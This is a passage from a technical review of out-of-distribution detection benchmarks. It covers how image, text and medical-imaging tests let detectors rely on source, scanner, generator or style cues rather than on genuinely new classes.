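4. Sort the classes by this average and form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
5. Take 11 groups at equal steps from the easiest to the hardest, which gives severity levels 0 to 10.

Performance fell to near chance at level 10. A drop was expected, because the levels come from the same scores that the test evaluates. Most classes appeared at every level for at least one classifier, so difficulty depends heavily on the model. Exceptions included the viceroy butterfly, which looks very like the monarch, a known class. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

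Averaging the results across levels would also hide differences. Replacing MSP with ODIN raised the AUROC of one vision transformer by 0.4 points at level 0 and by 9 points at level 10.

Personalised levels avoid favouring one network, but they make comparisons harder to interpret. At level 10, each classifier is tested on the 1,000 classes where it performs worst. A classifier that fails on only those 1,000 could score the same as one that fails on 5,000, and only the lower levels would show which was better.

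Sorting by confidence also concentrates labelling problems at the hard end. If a supposedly new class contains known objects, the classifier should be confident about them, which moves the class up the scale. Yang and colleagues point out that pictures of "basin", a C-OOD class, often look the same as those of the known class "lakeside". Rozumnyi and colleagues report results on a C-OOD sample that the NINCO team had cleaned, which cut it from 400 images to 212. Some of the near-chance performance at level 10 may therefore come from detectors correctly accepting known objects.

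### Letting CLIP measure the distance

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare choosing OOD images to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. An African bush elephant barely differs from the known class "African elephant", while a gasket differs greatly from most known classes. They argue that benchmarks should measure how much an image differs from the ID data instead of drawing a single line between ID and OOD.

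The IS-OOD benchmark measures changes in content and appearance separately. It rotates an image's CLIP features with a matrix W, then treats the first half of the result as content and the second half as appearance. W is trained on text, where it is easy to change content or appearance alone. For example, given the phrases "a photo of a fox", "a sketch of a fox" and "a photo of a truck", training pulls the first two together in the content half and the first and third together in the appearance half. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so the same matrix should also work on images.

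For each image in ImageNet-21k, they measure the distance to the tenth-nearest in-distribution image in each half. They then divide both distances into eight levels, which sorts about 11.6 million images into 64 groups.

The groups are very uneven in size. The group with the smallest change in both content and appearance has 472,201 images, but the group with the greatest change in content and the smallest change in appearance has only 898. No images combine the smallest change in content with the greatest change in appearance. By CLIP's measure, then, unfamiliar classes tend to have unfamiliar appearances even within one collection, so a shared source doesn't guarantee overlap in content.

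With a ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC rose by an average of 5.6 points for each level of content and fell by 2.0 points for each level of appearance. Long and colleagues conclude that content is the main influence on most detectors. This seems to conflict with the *ImageNet-OOD* experiments, in which detectors flagged cartoons of known objects more readily than photographs of new ones. But levels of content and appearance have no common unit, and ImageNet-21k contains few drastic changes of style. IS-OOD also measures how easily detectors flag new classes of varying appearance, rather than how often they wrongly flag known ones.

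### CLIP as the referee

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" that can measure both kinds of change fairly, assuming that its training covered everything in the benchmark. They tested the split between content and appearance features by classifying ImageNet-1k images with each half. The content half reached 67.5% accuracy, close to the 70.1% of the complete features. The appearance half reached only 7.3%, but this is 73 times the chance level of 0.1%, so it still contains some class information.

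CLIP can also measure only what its training texts describe. Those texts mention styles, lighting and visible defects such as blur, but they may not mention traces of file compression. Two images could then count as equally close in appearance even though a detector can easily tell them apart. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm, whose AUROC changed by only 1.3 points per level of content, relies on low-level features that CLIP can't extract.

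The choice of what counts as content also matters. IS-OOD treats beaches and snow as content because ImageNet-21k has classes with those names, whereas in the Waterbirds tests a detector was supposed to ignore the background.

Using CLIP to sort images for a test of CLIP-based detectors would be circular, because the sorting model and the detectors would share the same weaknesses. A benchmark could reduce this problem by sorting with several models trained in different ways, reporting how often they agree on an image's group, and excluding those models from the detectors it tests.

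### Generated and edited pairs

An image generator can supply the combinations that real collections lack. Long and colleagues used SDXL-Turbo to make Syn-IS, a set of 320,000 pictures with 5,000 in each of the 64 groups. They paired class names from ImageNet-21k with 51 styles, including watercolour, pixel art and papercut. This takes little computing, since one graphics processor can make about 400,000 such pictures a day.

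On these pictures, appearance had more influence on some detectors. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by 2.9 points per level of appearance and 2.7 per level of content. MSP's AUROC changed by only 0.2 points per level of appearance.

The generated pictures also bring a new cue, because the generator may leave traces in them. Most detectors did better on Syn-IS than on real photographs when the change in content was small, and Long and colleagues suspect that the detectors partly recognised these traces. The ID images were real photographs, so any such trace would distinguish the OOD images from them. Generating pictures of the known classes with the same model and styles would remove much of this advantage. Long and colleagues also grouped the pictures by prompt, so a picture that doesn't match its prompt may be in the wrong group.

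Editing offers closer matches because it can leave most of a picture unchanged. An editor could replace the dog in a photograph with a fox and keep the same lawn, light and camera. The edit might leave traces that a detector could use, so the known-class images would need editing too, replacing the original dog with another dog.

ICONIC-444 includes a physical version of this idea. Krumpl and colleagues drilled holes in pasta, broke pieces off and painted small coloured dots on it, then photographed the damaged pieces as separate classes. Of the 444 classes, 53 have defects made by hand. A piece of pasta with a dot on it is nearly identical to an undamaged piece, but a sorting machine should still reject it. The damaged and undamaged pieces went through the machine in separate sessions, so a detector could still use any difference between sessions to tell them apart.

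The table compares the new-class images in each design with the ID images used in the same test.

| Design | Source | Processing | Content overlap | Size | Remaining cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-21k | Similar collection procedure | Often high for objects, but no living things | 31,807 images, 637 classes | Absence of animals; earlier training on the new classes |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-1k validation set | Same as ID | Very high | 655 images, 522 classes | Few from the source, but selection favours deceptive images |
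| ICONIC-444, near-OOD | One sorting machine | Same camera and lighting, but crop size varies by class | Same background, with objects from similar to very different | 31,500 to 190,000 images per task | Crop size; recording session |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21k | Similar collection procedure | Not measured | 50,000 images at each of 11 levels | Known objects at hard levels; possibly unusual-looking images at easy ones |
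| IS-OOD, real images | ImageNet-21k | Similar collection procedure | Sorted by CLIP into 64 groups | About 11.6 million images | Link between content and appearance; cues that CLIP misses |
| Syn-IS | SDXL-Turbo | Generated, while ID images are photographs | Set by the prompts | 320,000 images | Traces of the generator; pictures that don't match their prompts |

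## Applying the same checks to text and medical images

Researchers who work on text also build tests by pairing separate datasets. They often use 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from internet discussion groups sorted by topic, as the ID data. The OOD data might be sentences from film reviews, picture captions, or requests to a voice assistant. These texts fit none of the newsgroup topics, but they also differ from the posts in length, vocabulary and style.

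Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) ran this test in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* with RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on varied text. Without training it further, they scored each text by how far its features lay from those of the ID texts. Against six of seven other collections, the AUROC rounded to 100% and FPR95 was 0%.

A detector can do almost as well when the OOD data contains no new classes. IMDB and SST-2 both consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative, but their reviews differ in length. With IMDB as ID data, a Mahalanobis detector on the same model separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 99.6%, whereas a detector that responded only to new classes would have scored about 50%.

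Uppaal and colleagues also split one collection of news articles by topic, so that the known and new classes came from the same source. The table compares this test with an ordinary one that uses a pair of separate datasets. RTE is a dataset of sentence pairs for testing logical inference.

| Test | Detector | AUROC, no further training | AUROC, trained on the ID classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups against RTE | Nearest neighbours | 100.0% | 92.2% |
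| 20 Newsgroups against RTE | Mahalanobis | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| News topics against held-out topics | Nearest neighbours | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| News topics against held-out topics | Mahalanobis | 55.0% | 87.7% |

Training on the ID classes made the detectors worse at recognising another collection and better at recognising a new topic, as it did for DINOv2 on single-domain images. Without further training, the Mahalanobis detector looks perfect at recognising another collection but is close to chance at recognising a new topic.

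### Background and meaning

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's features into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which don't. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. A change from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift, whereas news on a topic not seen in training is a semantic shift.

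They use this division to predict which detectors will notice which shift. If the two kinds of feature are independent and the background doesn't depend on the label, then

p(y|x) ∝ p(φₛ|y) p(y).

The background has dropped out, so the confidence of an ideal classifier can't respond to it. A model of p(x) responds to both parts.

Their density detector uses GPT-2, an early language model, further trained on the ID texts. It can't simply use a text's total probability, because that shrinks with every extra word. If each word has a probability of 1/50, a 20-word text has a total probability of 50⁻²⁰ and a 200-word text has 50⁻²⁰⁰. The detector would flag long texts whatever they were about. Arora and colleagues therefore use perplexity, which averages over the T tokens (words or pieces of words):

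PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

Both texts in the example have a perplexity of 50.

The table gives AUROC for some of their 14 pairs. The last column comes from a classifier they trained to tell the two sets apart using only word counts. SNLI, like RTE, tests logical inference, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses.

| ID data | OOD data | Main shift | Perplexity | MSP | Word counts |
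|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% | 72.0% |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Other categories | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% | 99.6% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% | 99.8% |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% | 100.0% |
| SNLI | RTE | Background | 94.6% | 78.7% | 99.8% |

MSP detected both semantic shifts better than perplexity did, while perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. Word counts identified the source with an AUROC of at least 96.7% on every background pair. They were nearly as accurate on the Wikipedia categories, where the words that distinguish the categories are probably the names of the new subjects.

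A more controlled test, analogous to changing only the resizing method for images, left the reviews unchanged and varied the text around them. Arora and colleagues added passages to SST-2 reviews on both sides, from Wikipedia on the ID side and from online comments on the OOD side. The perplexity detector improved as the added passages grew from 25 to 200 words, although neither side contained a new class.

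Perplexity also shares a weakness with density models of images, which assign high likelihood to simple pictures. Language models can easily predict repetitive text, so perplexity's AUROC fell to 19.6% when the added text was "and true is true" repeated five times. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a possible correction, which takes the ratio of the likelihoods from a pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version. Repetition should raise both likelihoods, so much of its effect should cancel.

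The same experiments help show when a change of source is a good reason to flag a text. The sentiment classifier trained on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2 and 94.4% accurate on Yelp. The perplexity detector would flag nearly all the Yelp reviews, and almost all of those warnings would be useless to a user who wants correct answers. The accuracy of the classifier trained on SNLI fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE, so a warning about the source would be useful there.

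### A cheap baseline for text

Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, include a baseline that needs neither class labels nor a neural network. It works in three steps:

1. Count the words in each text, giving more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection (a scheme called TF-IDF).
2. Compress the counts to 100 numbers.
3. Fit a boundary around the ID texts with a one-class support vector machine, and score new texts by their position relative to it.

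With SST-2 as ID data and four other collections as OOD data, this baseline had an AUROC of 78.0%. On CLINC150, where the new requests resemble the known ones in style, it had 58.5%. A detector that used every layer of RoBERTa, again without labels, scored 99.8% and 78.6%, respectively. Word counts therefore explain part of the SST-2 result, but not all. RoBERTa may be using cues that the baseline ignores, such as word order.

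### New requests to a voice assistant

CLINC150 is a dataset of short requests such as "can you tell me a joke about politicians". Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid crowd workers to write 22,500 requests covering 150 intents (things a user wants done) and 1,200 "out-of-scope" requests that fit none of them.

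Their procedure controls several cues that can distinguish separately collected datasets. They used the same kind of crowd work to collect in-scope and out-of-scope requests, converted all of them to lower case, and removed the final punctuation. No prompt contributed more than four out-of-scope requests, so a detector couldn't do well by learning a few topics. They also checked by hand for requests that matched known intents, because only about 69% of those written for out-of-scope prompts were out of scope.

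The best system flagged only 66% of the out-of-scope requests, even with 250 examples of them to train on. BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, identified known intents with about 97% accuracy but flagged only 59% of the out-of-scope requests under the same conditions.

Requests that share a style may still differ in topic. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, examined 100 of the out-of-scope requests and found four about banking and none about credit cards. A banking assistant is therefore tested mostly on requests unrelated to banking.

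The researchers made a harder test by holding out five of the 15 banking intents, choosing ones that resembled those they kept. For example, a question about when a bill is due became out-of-scope, while a question about how much is owed stayed known. With five training examples per intent, RoBERTa flagged 97.0% of the original out-of-scope requests but 78.4% of the held-out ones. The classifier still mixed up most pairs of confusing intents when the researchers masked the five most common words each pair shared, so shared words were not the only cause.

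Other researchers hold out intents at random. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) keeps 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and repeats each test five times. As with images, a random split mixes easy and hard cases.

### What language models have changed

By 2026, classifying requests into known intents was nearly solved. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) reports 98.0% accuracy on CLINC150's 150 intents, but its test excluded the out-of-scope requests.

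A language model can now classify intents and detect out-of-scope messages without training on examples. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes the usual prompt, which lists the intents and defines an extra out-of-scope label. The model outputs a label directly, so the method needs no score or threshold.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared this approach, using the small commercial language model Claude Haiku 4.5, with a RoBERTa classifier trained on CLINC150, including 250 out-of-scope examples.

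| System | Accuracy on known intents | Out-of-scope requests flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% |

The second numerical column makes Claude look like a much better detector, but part of its lead comes from flagging more readily. F1 combines the share of out-of-scope requests caught, R, with the share of flags that are correct, P:

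F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision works out to about 98% for RoBERTa and 84% for Claude. In a test with 1,000 out-of-scope requests and 4,500 known ones, RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 11 known requests and Claude about 160. RoBERTa could have caught more out-of-scope requests with a looser threshold. Comparing AUROCs would show which model ranks the requests better, but a single answer from a language model doesn't provide the scores needed to compute one.

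As with CLIPN and the held-out cars, a language model may have learned about the requests labelled new during training, and may detect them only because they aren't on its list. It may also have trained on CLINC150 itself, which has been public since 2019. Rodrigues and Vas show the practical benefit of working from a list. They split the 150 intents into two halves and gave Claude only the relevant half each time. Claude was about 94% accurate on both. A RoBERTa classifier trained on one half scored 0% on the other because it could not output those labels.

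Out-of-distribution detection on text isn't solved in general. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaced the usual average of a text's token features with a learned weighting. FPR95 fell from 27.8% to 4.7% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% on English-to-French translation.

### Scanners, hospitals and stains

Medical images carry strong traces of where they came from. The scanner affects brightness, noise and sharpness, and a laboratory's stain changes the colour of tissue. Staff at some hospitals also include rulers or labels in the images. If the images of a new disease all come from a different hospital, a detector can find them from these traces without recognising anything about the disease.

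*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the OpenOOD framework to medicine. Its three benchmarks, built from 14 datasets, each have a covariate-shifted, a near-OOD and a far-OOD group.

| ID data | Classifier's task | Covariate-shifted | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue under a microscope (MIDOG) | Find dividing cells | Other scanners | Other tumour types | Cell samples with other stains |
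| Gallbladder surgery (PhaKIR) | Name the instrument | Smoke | Other instruments and operations | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain MRI (OASIS-3) | Detect Alzheimer's disease | Another scanner or type of MRI | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | Heart and abdomen |

They removed some obvious cues. Many of the surgical videos in one OOD dataset had a black border, so they cropped it out. They also discarded instruments that appeared in the ID classes, and turned the scans from one MRI machine to match the orientation of the rest.

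Detectors that work well on photographs often did badly here. Over the three near-OOD groups, ReAct averaged 58.7%, ASH 57.6%, MSP 53.2% and the energy score 48.8%. Feature-based scores did better, with 80.7% for ViM and 78.6% for Mahalanobis. One reason is that the classifiers were overconfident. The instrument classifier gave its "grasper" predictions an average probability of 79% on ID images, but 94% on pictures of robotic instruments absent from its training data.

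MDSEns, a version of Mahalanobis that combines distances from every layer, was by far the best detector, averaging 96.1%. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead. The tissue benchmark illustrates why, because some of its new tumour types came from the same scanner, institute and staining procedure as the ID images. The table groups the results by what differed from the ID images.

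| Change from the ID images | MDSEns | Mahalanobis, last features only | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only (two sets) | 99.2% | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Tumour type, plus scanner or stain (five sets) | 99.5% | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| Tumour type only (two sets) | 72.6% | 58.1% | 56.9% |

MDSEns separated images almost perfectly whenever the scanner or stain changed, with or without a new tumour type. It uses the network's early layers, which respond to edges and colours. But it was also the best of the 24 detectors on both sets where only the tumour type changed, so it detects more than scanner or stain changes. The comparison somewhat favours MDSEns, because it sets each layer's weight using validation examples that include OOD images.

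The near-OOD label is also debatable here. The classifier's labels still apply to dividing cells from another kind of tumour, so a detector meant strictly to find new classes should accept these cells. Gutbrod and colleagues, however, accept datasets of this kind as near-OOD when they expect the classifier to become unreliable on them.

### Removing a ruler from the picture

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, studied rulers in a dataset of skin lesion photographs and annotations in a dataset of breast ultrasound images. They trained classifiers on the images without these markings and used the 478 marked images as OOD data. They also made a clean copy of each marked image by covering the marking with a patch from elsewhere in the same image, so the lesion stayed the same.

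The copies showed that a marking can make a classifier *more* confident, and that some diagnoses were correct only when the marking was present. MSP was therefore unlikely to detect the markings. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18, first for distinguishing marked images from unmarked ones, then for distinguishing wrong diagnoses from right ones.

| Images | Markings, MSP | Markings, Mahalanobis | Wrong diagnoses, MSP | Wrong diagnoses, Mahalanobis |
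|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, rulers | 49.3% | 76.9% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Breast, annotations | 55.8% | 77.1% | 66.3% | 52.7% |

Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest using both detectors, one to catch unfamiliar images and the other to catch doubtful diagnoses, although this rejects more images.

The detection figures compare marked images with images of other patients, so the markings may not explain all of the difference. Only 3% of the annotated ultrasound images show a normal breast, compared with 23% of the others, presumably because staff annotate what looks abnormal. A stricter test would compare the detector's score for each marked image with its score for a copy of the same image with the markings patched over. An empty area of the marked image should be patched too, so that both versions carry any trace of editing.

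### A cheap baseline for scans, and when to flag one

A histogram of brightness is a good label-free baseline for three-dimensional scans. *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022) counts the points in a scan that fall into each brightness range and computes a Mahalanobis distance from those counts. Shuffling the scan's points would leave the score unchanged, so the score contains no information about shape or position.

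Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, compared this brightness-histogram baseline with neural detectors for segmentation models, which outline organs or lesions. The baseline's average FPR95 (lower is better) was 25%, against 31% for the best detector designed for segmentation and 59% for the best general one. A new organ also changes the histogram, so the baseline's good score doesn't prove that scanner differences are responsible. But a neural detector's score is little evidence that it recognises anatomy if it can't beat the histogram baseline.

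Gutbrod and colleagues argue that medical detectors should often flag images from a new scanner instead of being penalised for it, because hospitals may lack the data to train a classifier that works on every machine. But once a hospital has tested its classifier on labelled scans from the new machine and found it reliable, flagging every scan from it only adds work.

Their surgical videos show that the same cue can matter in one image and not in another. In frames with medium smoke, the instrument is still clearly visible, and the smoke is often in a part of the image that the classifier hardly uses. In frames with heavy smoke, the instrument is hard to see, so a warning is justified even though the instrument's class is known. For a classifier that names organs, medium smoke might be enough to justify a warning.
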